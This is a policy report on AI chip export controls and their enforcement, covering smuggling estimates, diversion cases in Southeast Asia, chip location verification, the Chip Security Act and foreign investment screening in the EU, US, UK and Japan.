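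Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that he pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The US government cleared 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

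Beijing then became the main obstacle. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed the American controls. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The US administration had not withdrawn its approval, but it had never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell China the newer Blackwell chips.

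Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later. The Treasury and the State Department had helped draft the new curbs on remote access. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* attributed the curbs to divisions within the administration. These divisions help explain why, in 2026, one part of the government was speeding up chip sales to China while another was restricting chip rentals.

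### Is Washington asking allies for more than it does itself?

European critics of the MATCH Act see a double standard in Washington's chip sales to China, and they have a case. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong have about 12 times the computing power that Poland's quota under the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it to import over three years. Several Chinese companies each received 10,000 H200s, which have about 13 times the computing power at which a data centre in Germany now needs an American licence to serve those companies.

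The administration argues that selling chips to China and withholding chipmaking machines both slow the growth of China's own chip industry. An immersion lithography machine would let a Chinese factory make chips for many years and reduce its dependence on foreign ones, whereas an H200 is a single chip, two generations behind Nvidia's best. Officials also want Chinese developers to keep using American technology, so that their spending goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this second argument for the H20 in July 2025.

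That distinction is sound and makes the two policies less contradictory than they first appear, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint. An H200 can help train a military model as soon as someone installs it, and the stated purpose of the original chip controls was to prevent that. ASML warns that a ban would speed up Chinese substitutes, and the administration uses the same argument to justify selling chips. American officials would need to explain why they accept this argument when it helps Nvidia but not when it helps ASML, and the difference between chips and machines is only part of an explanation.

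The critics overlook that the pressure for a deadline on machines comes mainly from Congress, where many members also oppose the chip sales. They also overlook that the Netherlands still licenses some machines for China, so neither government has a complete ban. Nvidia's halt in November removed the most visible example of the double standard, but a company's unexplained decision gives allies no assurance about American policy. A published limit on chip sales to China would do more to persuade them.

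### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, at a meeting in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers critical minerals, energy, chipmaking, data centres and AI models. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the opening declaration with the United States. The Netherlands attended but did not sign. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026, and India signed in February.

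The EU took part in the December meeting as a guest. Press accounts differ on whether it has since joined. Membership would not by itself change what European companies may export.

The members promise in the declaration to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, pursue joint investments, respond to unfair trade practices such as dumping, and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The last promise is the closest the declaration comes to export controls, but it is a political commitment that does not require members to change their export laws. The declaration has no list of controlled goods, no procedure for deciding licences, and no penalty for a member that sells what another has restricted.

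Signing does not guarantee access to American chips. Singapore and Israel signed on the same day, among the first countries to do so. Eleven months later, BIS put Singapore on the list of five countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion. Under the November rule, a chip designer headquartered in Israel cannot become an "authorized" designer, a status open to companies from closer American partners and Taiwan. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

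Pax Silica could still make later agreements easier, since officials who work together on minerals and investment may find it simpler to discuss export controls. It includes Japan and South Korea but, unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, not Russia. But the binding terms are in national regulations and in bilateral agreements such as Taiwan's promise to adopt the American foreign direct product rule.

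## Enforcing chip controls across borders

BIS decides who may buy controlled AI chips, but it cannot easily track where they go. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and many go into servers that are built and sold abroad without entering the United States. BIS therefore relies on company records and on the police and customs services of other countries, and some of those countries do not treat a breach of American export rules as a crime.

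### From the factory to the data centre

| Stage | What officials can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Who ordered the chip | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Sales to server builders and large buyers | Later sales by those buyers |
| Server builder or distributor | The end user named by the buyer | Whether that company will keep the servers |
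| Customs | Declared contents, value and next destination | Any destination after that |
| Data centre | How many chips are there on the day of a visit | Where the chips go after the visit |
| Use | The operator's customers, if it discloses them | Who those customers are working for |

Diversion usually happens after an apparently lawful sale. A buyer in a permitted country says it will use the servers itself, then passes them to someone who sends them on to China. The supplier has the buyer's signed statement, and the customs service has an accurate declaration for one leg of the journey, so neither sees anything wrong.

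Sales figures do not show where chips are either. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one financial year, but its government said only 1 percent of Nvidia's chips arrived there for use in data centres, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Much of that gap could be innocent, because a company can pay from a Singapore office for servers it installs elsewhere. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the American controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

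### How many chips have reached China

The most recent detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch thinks the computing power smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the smuggled chips were more powerful.

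The researchers estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, they collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

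The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Assuming 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total is 1.3 million if those cases are 10 percent of all smuggling, 520,000 if they are 25 percent, and about 160,000 if they are 80 percent. Epoch based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

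The other method starts with the dealers in China. Epoch multiplied their estimated number, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The central estimate was 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the export side.

CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended that work to 2025 and, according to Epoch, reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

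The three ranges overlap, but they confirm one another less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for counting dealers. Epoch's export-side estimate is more independent, but two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 90 percent of the computing power in its table of alleged diversions, and the allegations in both are unproven. It is reasonable to conclude that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips to China, but not to rely on any single figure. Epoch's estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

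### Singapore's fraud cases

An anonymous tip led Singapore's police to a group of companies that had been buying servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. The police investigated 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Prosecutors allege that, between November 2023 and February 2025, managers of the Aperia Group told the suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026, and police froze or seized assets worth about 56 million Singapore dollars, with most of that value in one house, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

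In November a fifth person appeared in court (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Prosecutors say his two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, with reason to believe the servers were linked to a crime. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the servers contained about 7,300 chips in total.

Singapore is prosecuting the case as fraud against the suppliers, not as a breach of American export controls, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the chips reached China. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that it was unclear whether they stayed there. The fraud charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, but it requires deception. If a supplier knew the real destination and sold the servers anyway, Singapore would need a different law. Its customs service is also investigating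 possible offences under the country's customs and trade laws, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three men to be charged for fraud by false representation* (2025).

### Supermicro and other American prosecutions

In the United States, prosecutors can charge people with the illegal export itself. In March 2026 they charged three people associated with the server builder Supermicro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. They allege that the servers went to an intermediary company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them to China. According to Epoch, the indictment specifically identifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025.

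BIS put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the charges became public. A hold can stop further sales quickly, but prosecutors need far more evidence to convict anyone, and much of it may be abroad.

Smaller cases have moved faster. Hao Global reached a plea deal in a case in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have gone to China. The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Smugglers therefore run a real risk of prosecution, but these figures don't measure how often they avoid it.

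### Megaspeed

Four governments have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs AI data centres, but US authorities have announced no charges. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS agents and Singaporean officers then jointly inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

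Press reports quoted by Epoch say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

In early 2026, Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found server racks that had apparently never been unpacked, but no chips. A senior Indonesian official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, according to The Jakarta Post's *The National Police raided Megaspeed Jakarta office in early 2026* (2026). The police declined to comment on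 the quantities.

But Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia after another Megaspeed subsidiary imported it. Malaysia's trade ministry is still investigating with Singapore and the United States. Megaspeed denies treating compliance as secondary and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

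Each government acted when asked, but the Indonesian search came more than a year after the investigation began in 2024. A joint register of serial numbers would have let officials in all three Southeast Asian countries compare what arrived with what they could find, instead of searching one site at a time.

### The TSMC chips in Huawei's processors

The largest known failure involved chips made by TSMC, not smuggled Nvidia chips. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had been making matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

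Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B chips before production stopped. Each has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, so 2 million of them would equal about 650,000 H100s, before any losses in packaging. That is close to Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and that estimate does not include the Ascend chips.

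A customs inspection would not have caught this, because Sophgo ordered the chips openly. Only TSMC could have compared the design with Huawei's products. In January 2025 BIS therefore told chip factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is controlled unless an approved designer ordered it or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule moves the burden of proof to the factory and its customer. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

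Taiwan did not put Huawei on its own entity list until June 2025. Before then, Taiwanese prosecutors would have struggled to treat the sale as an export offence, even if TSMC had known that Huawei was involved.

### What enforcement needs from an ally

The most basic requirement for enforcing chip controls abroad is an offence under local law. Singapore used fraud law because it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Malaysia took a more direct route in July 2025 by requiring a permit for the export, transit or transshipment of advanced American AI chips. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. A company that exports these chips without a permit breaks Malaysian law, even if it did not deceive its supplier.

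Malaysia's permit does not cover chips that stay in the country, so it has no effect on a data centre that rents them to Chinese customers. Enforcement also depends on officials noticing undeclared shipments. The trade ministry has said it could introduce further restrictions.

BIS also needs the host government's consent to conduct an end-use check abroad, because it has no authority to search premises there. These visits confirm that a product is where it should be and in the right hands. Since October 2022, BIS has put pressure on governments that delay them. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company it wanted to visit on its Unverified List, which makes purchases harder, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. The penalty falls on the buyer, even if it did nothing to cause the delay, which gives buyers a reason to press their own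 government to allow the visit.

Shared customs data would help inspectors choose where to go. When a server travels from Taiwan through Singapore to Malaysia, each customs service records only its own part of the route. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. Such estimates can help identify a country that imports more chips than its data centres could hold. But officials need company names and serial numbers to trace a particular server, which governments often treat as confidential.

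### How much BIS can check

The US Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 staff in 2024 to cover all dual-use items and destinations. It had 11 export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In the 2023 financial year it completed about 1,500 end-use checks, its highest total up to then, but many were on goods other than chips.

There is no official figure for the share of AI chip shipments that BIS checks, but a rough calculation is possible:

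1. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025, according to figures the company gave and Epoch AI used. Over three years, that is about 2.3 million a year.
2. At eight chips to a server, this makes about 290,000 servers a year. If a quarter of them go to buyers outside the United States, the total is about 73,000.
3. The 917 servers in the Singapore case came in 41 transactions, or about 22 at a time. At that size, 73,000 servers would make about 3,300 orders.
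4. If BIS devoted one in ten of its 1,500 checks to AI chips, it could visit the buyers in 150 of those orders, or about 5 percent.

If half the servers went abroad, the share would fall to about 2 percent. If BIS used a third of all its checks on AI chips, the share would rise to about 15 percent. Large buyers order far more than the average of 22 servers, so one visit to a big data centre can cover many more chips. BIS would therefore gain more by choosing its visits well than by spreading them evenly, but a buyer that receives a small order may well never be inspected.

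BIS has also been losing experienced officials. Kevin Kurland, who had worked there for 28 years, left in December 2025. Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles* reports that Dan Clutch, a former acting head of export enforcement, had already joined the machinery maker Caterpillar, and that Matthew Borman, one of the most influential export control officials for decades, had moved to a law firm. Limits on travel to Wassenaar meetings have also reduced officials' contact with foreign counterparts.

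Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is also engaging less with industry, even as it stresses enforcement. Less contact makes enforcement harder, because server builders and distributors are often the first to see a suspicious order and need to know what officials are looking for.

Congress could get more information without hiring many more inspectors. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Singapore case began with a tip, which supports the idea. But the bill would also increase the work of investigating tips.

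### Checking where a chip is by timing a signal

A chip could also report on itself. Engineers can use the time a signal takes to travel to set a limit on how far away a chip is:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Only that chip can produce the signature.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

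No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

Maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × (reply time − processing time, in milliseconds) ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, ignoring processing time, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because signals cannot travel faster than light. It therefore cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The real distance will be shorter than 1,500 kilometres, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely take a straight route.

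If a chip's reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is at most 6,000 kilometres away. A reply this slow doesn't show whether the chip is in China or nearby on a slow network. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because its owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early.

Checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies to trusted servers requires those servers to be close to the data centres. The method works poorly near borders. For example, a chip in Hong Kong would be hard to tell from one in neighbouring Shenzhen. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another computer could reply in its place. A chip that never replies may be in China, but it may also be broken or disconnected for security reasons. Investigators would therefore get a list of chips to look for, which is more than they have now, but not proof of smuggling. The method also cannot show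 who is using a chip remotely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats adding location functions to a chip's built-in software as a well-defined technical task, but lists enforcing export controls and reporting suspicious shipments to allies among the problems with no tidy solution. The cases above support this view, since officials already had reasons to suspect Megaspeed and still could not establish where its chips were.

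The chip industry has been less confident that tracking is technically feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Better evidence of feasibility came on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits.

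That requirement will be more effective with companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia than with a reseller that plans to disappear after one large order.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, and companies would have to report unauthorised movements or changes of user.

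Accounts of the bill differ on whether it requires location tracking. The House committee on China calls location verification mandatory in a statement reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, while ZDNet Korea reports that it is not mandatory. The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea. It lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's site, so the department could comply without requiring any chip to send a signal.

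In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". A buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The objection is sound, although the quoted wording does not stop Commerce from ordering surprise visits. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait.

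On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, he was the last legislator who had to approve the package before its release. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act's limits on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill.

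If the Chip Security Act becomes law, Commerce's choice of how to verify chip locations will affect allies. Inspections would need the host government's consent and probably its staff, and Malaysia and Indonesia may not have staff to spare. Location signals from the chips would need neither, but they would let American officials track equipment inside other countries' data centres. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible tracking functions in the H20, and buyers elsewhere could raise the same concern. Commerce could reduce this concern by letting each ally run the trusted servers used to locate chips on its territory and share only the alerts.

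## How governments screen incoming foreign investment together

Export controls do not stop a foreign company from buying a chip designer, so governments rely on screening incoming investment. The European Union has an elaborate system for coordinating screening among its member states, because a company in one may have laboratories, suppliers and customers in several others. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan each screen under their own laws and share the information those laws allow them to.

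### The 2019 rules and the Xella judgment

The EU's first screening law, Regulation 2019/452, became fully operational in October 2020. It created the cooperation mechanism but did not require member states to screen foreign investments. Fourteen of them had no screening system when the regulation entered into force in April 2019, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Update To The EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). A foreign investor could buy a company in one of those states and expand from there through the single market.

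Investors could also buy through an EU subsidiary. The 2019 definition of a foreign investor left out companies established in the EU, even those with owners elsewhere. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the Hungarian government's refusal to let Xella, a Hungarian building materials company whose chain of owners led to Bermuda, buy a Hungarian quarry business. As National Law Review's *Harmonised, But Not Uniform* explains, the court held that the 2019 regulation did not cover purchases by EU companies, and that national screening had to respect internal market rules such as the freedom of establishment. The court did not consider the supply of gravel, sand and clay to local builders important enough to justify the refusal.

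A member state could still stop an EU buyer that seriously threatened its security, and many had national laws for this. But they had no general duty to tell other member states about such cases.

The replacement is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), which entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 January 2028. Parliament approved it by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions. Raphaël Glucksmann, who steered it through Parliament, said it would end the "wilful blindness" of governments that had let foreign actors take over sensitive sectors, according to European Interest's *Parliament urges Commission to protect EU sensitive sectors from dangerous foreign investments* (2026).

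All 27 member states must now have a screening system, though they all already had one by the time Cyprus, the last without, started screening in April 2026. The larger changes are a minimum list of sectors and the inclusion of EU companies under foreign control. Under the legal test in Xella, which still applies, a government that restricts an investment must point to a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

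### What every member state must screen

From 2028, foreign investors will need authorisation before they complete an investment that gives them a say in running an EU company in any of these areas:

- dual-use items on the EU's common export control list, and military goods
- semiconductors, quantum technology and some kinds of AI
- strategic raw materials
- transport, energy and digital infrastructure that the member state considers critical
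- exchanges, payment systems and other central parts of the financial system
- voter databases and voting systems

The first entry ties screening to export controls. When the Commission adds a machine to the common list, foreign investors will also need permission to buy the companies that make it.

The semiconductor entry is much broader than any export control. It covers chip design, design software, fabrication, packaging, chipmaking equipment and its core components, and materials. It has no performance threshold, so it applies to makers of simple power chips as well as designers of AI chips.

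The AI entry covers technology and know-how "specifically related to" AI systems used for one of two purposes:

- "general-purpose AI models", or AI systems built on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application"
- "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or "AI systems based on such models"

The terms come from the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which limits the group to very large models. It is unclear from the wording whether the space and defence condition applies to general-purpose models themselves or only to systems based on them. It probably applies to both, because otherwise the first line would already cover every model in the second.

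Many AI companies therefore fall outside the minimum. It does not cover a company whose software reads X-rays or checks welds with a model trained only for that job, or a bank that uses AI without developing it. It covers a data centre that rents out AI chips only if its government has designated it as critical digital infrastructure. According to the National Law Review article, the AI entry is deliberately narrow.

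The regulation may be broader than it looks. Read literally, it requires a foreign buyer to get permission to acquire a start-up that builds a customer service assistant on a leading American model, because the start-up is developing an AI system based on a model with systemic risk. A company that trains its own specialised model to recognise vehicles in drone footage is a more obvious security concern, but it would be covered only if its product were on the dual-use or military list.

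Member states may screen more than the regulation requires, including greenfield investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new business instead of buying one. Under the common rules, a Chinese chip company could open a design office beside a European competitor and hire the competitor's engineers without needing permission. Sweden does screen such projects, and in December 2024 it stopped the Chinese company Putailai from building a battery materials plant, as Jones Day's *Beware Of FDI Screening* (2026) reports. Screening also gives governments little power over companies that already have foreign owners, such as the Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

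### The cooperation mechanism step by step

The member state where the target company is based, called the host state, runs the review. All the periods below are in calendar days.

1. The buyer files with the host state's screening authority before completing the purchase. The authority has 45 days for an initial review and then decides whether to open an in-depth investigation, for which the regulation sets no time limit.
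2. The host state notifies the Commission and the other member states of certain cases. It has 15 days from the filing if a foreign government controls the buyer, if the buyer is under EU sanctions, or if another member state refused one of its earlier investments. It has 45 days if it opens an in-depth investigation and the target takes part in an EU programme or belongs to a group with a subsidiary in another member state.
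3. Other member states have 15 days from the notification to announce that they will comment. The Commission has 20 days to announce an opinion. They can ask the host state for more information at the same time.
4. If they ask for nothing, comments are due 20 days after the notification and the Commission's opinion after 30. If they do ask, the deadlines are 15 and 25 days after the answer arrives. The host state can extend the deadlines once, by up to 20 days, when important new facts emerge.
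5. The host state waits for these deadlines to pass, except in urgent security cases. It must hold a meeting on the risks if the Commission or a state that commented requests one.
6. The host state decides. Within seven days of the decision taking effect, it sends the Commission and the states concerned the result and its main reasons, including why it disagreed with them.

Comments and opinions do not bind the host state. It must give them "due consideration", but it can approve a purchase even if every other member state objects. The 2019 rules required a host state to take "utmost account" of a Commission opinion about an EU programme. The new regulation weakens that duty by dropping the phrase, but it now requires the host state to explain any disagreement, whatever the subject.

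If the host state itself concludes that an investment would probably harm security or public order, it must act. It can impose conditions, such as limits on the buyer's voting rights or access to technology, or a promise to keep supplying a particular customer. It may prohibit the investment only if nothing milder would deal with the risk.

Other states can also raise concerns about an investment that the host state never notified, for up to 15 months after the investment is completed. The host state can decline to screen it, but must give its reasons in writing if a meeting does not settle the matter.

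### An invented case under both sets of rules

Suppose a private Chinese electronics group owns an Irish company, which agrees to buy a Dutch designer of AI chips. The Dutch company has a subsidiary in Germany, where 60 engineers work on the same chips.

| Question | 2019 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does this count as a foreign investment? | Generally no, because the buyer is an EU company | Yes, because a Chinese group controls the buyer |
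| Must the Netherlands screen it? | Only if Dutch law says so | Yes, because the target designs chips |
| Must the Netherlands notify Germany? | No | Yes, if it opens an in-depth investigation |
| Can Germany send formal comments? | Generally no | Yes |
| Who decides about the Dutch company? | The Netherlands | The Netherlands |

The Dutch authority might well have examined the purchase under the old rules, because Dutch law covers buyers of any nationality. Of its 91 investigations in 2025, 41 involved investors from the Netherlands, according to Mondaq's *BTI Annual Report 2025*. But under those rules Germany had no assured way of hearing about the purchase, even though most of the engineers might be there. The rules made an exception for companies set up purely to avoid screening, but the Irish company might have had a real business for years.

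Under the new rules, the case could run as follows:

1. On day 0 the buyer files in the Netherlands. It should try to file in Germany on the same day, because the German subsidiary also develops chips and Germany will probably have to screen that part.
2. On day 45 the Dutch authority opens an in-depth investigation and notifies the other member states and the Commission.
3. By day 60 Germany announces that it will comment, and asks which design files the buyer would be able to see. By day 65 the Commission announces an opinion and asks for the same information.
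4. On day 70 the Netherlands answers.
5. Germany's comments are due by day 85 and the Commission's opinion by day 95. The Netherlands can decide after that.

If the Chinese government controlled the group, the Netherlands would have to notify the case by day 15. With the same response times, it could decide after day 65, a month earlier.

The procedure has a weak point if the group is private. When the Dutch authority finds no need for an in-depth investigation, it has to notify Germany only if it thinks the purchase could harm another country's security. Germany would then depend on Dutch officials to recognise a risk to German security. The filing in Germany solves that here, but it would not help a country whose defence industry merely buys the chips.

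Suppose Germany wants the purchase prohibited, and the Netherlands prefers to approve it on condition that the buyer cannot access the design files. Germany cannot overrule the Dutch decision, but it can use its own law to stop the buyer from taking over the German subsidiary. The buyer may not want the company without the 60 engineers who work there. Germany therefore has more influence through its national powers than through its right to comment.

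Legal 500's *EU Foreign Direct Investment Screening* (2026) states that the new rules apply to transactions that close on or after 17 January 2028. But the regulation exempts investments that a member state is already screening on that day, so an investor who files in late 2027 could stay under the old rules even if the purchase closes months later.

### Screening in the United States, Britain and Japan

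The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury, can review any investment that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. The committee can impose conditions, but only the President can prohibit a purchase.

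| | EU from 2028 | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Host member state | CFIUS, or the President for a prohibition | A government minister | Finance ministry and the ministry for the sector |
| When investors must file | Investments in the minimum sectors | Some critical technology and foreign government investments | Stakes above 25% in designated sectors | Stakes of 1% in listed companies, or any stake in unlisted ones, in designated sectors |
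| Time for review | 45 days, then no common limit | 45 days, up to 60 more, then 15 for the President | 30 working days, then up to 75 more | 30 days, extendable to five months |
| Easier terms | None by country | Investors from a few trusted countries | None by country | Many passive investors |

American law connects investment screening to export controls. An investor in a critical technology company generally has to file with CFIUS if the company would need a licence to export that technology to the investor's country. Tighter chip controls on China therefore bring more Chinese investments before CFIUS without any change to the screening law.

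CFIUS reviews investors from some allies less strictly than those from others. The Treasury named Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as "excepted foreign states" in 2020 and added New Zealand in 2022. The list left out Japan, South Korea and every EU member. Qualifying investors from the listed countries do not have to file, and CFIUS does not review their smaller stakes, though it can still review takeovers. A Chinese-owned company in London does not qualify, because the exemption depends on who owns and runs the investor. To keep its status, a country has to screen foreign investment effectively itself and coordinate with the United States, so allies benefit from building systems like the American one. In May 2025 the Treasury announced a faster procedure for known investors from allied countries, based on information about the individual investor.

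EU governments could not copy the American list, because the new regulation forbids screening rules that discriminate between non-EU countries. But they may consider whether an investor's home country can force companies to hand over information for intelligence purposes without proper oversight. Officials can apply that test to a Chinese investor without naming China in the law.

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, applies to buyers of every nationality, including British ones. Investors must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in a designated sector, such as AI or advanced computing hardware. A purchase completed without the required approval is legally void. The government can also call in other purchases for review up to five years afterwards.

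Japan begins screening at a much lower stake. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which also governs its export controls, requires foreign investors to notify the government before buying 1 percent of a listed company in a designated sector, such as chipmaking equipment. Investors are often exempt if they stay out of management and do not seek access to secret technology. In 2025 Japan withdrew this exemption from investors that a foreign government can compel to collect information for it.

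A Chinese investor seeking 5 percent of a chip equipment maker could have to notify Japan but not Britain, while an EU government would ask whether the stake gave the investor real influence over the company. As a result, even allies that agree about a technology can learn of a purchase at different times, or not at all.

### What governments can tell each other

A screening file may contain a company's trade secrets, the names of hidden owners and reports from intelligence services. Companies would disclose less if they expected governments to share the file with each other, and intelligence services would stop contributing reports.

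American law therefore keeps CFIUS filings confidential, but since 2018 it has allowed the committee to share information with allied governments when national security requires it. The British Act also lets ministers pass information to foreign authorities. The new EU regulation allows, but does not require, member states and the Commission to cooperate with other countries on screening. The EU and the United States set up a working group on screening in 2021.

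Suppose German officials learn from a Dutch notification that the same undisclosed shareholder is behind two Chinese funds, one of which is now bidding for a company in Japan. Under the EU regulation, Germany may use the information only for the purpose the Netherlands shared it for, unless its source agrees to another use. If part of it is classified, Germany also needs written consent before lowering the classification. Japan would probably learn about the shareholder eventually, but its 30-day period might have ended by then. Officials can speed this up by asking the investor for permission to share its file, but investors who are hiding something are the least likely to agree.

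Sharing information within the EU should become easier. By July 2027 the Commission must set up a secure database of investments notified since October 2020, including what member states decided about them. Italian officials could then see, for example, that Spain had refused the same buyer. The database must include the companies, the outcome and which states commented, but it is not required to include the reasons, so Italy would still have to ask Spain for them.

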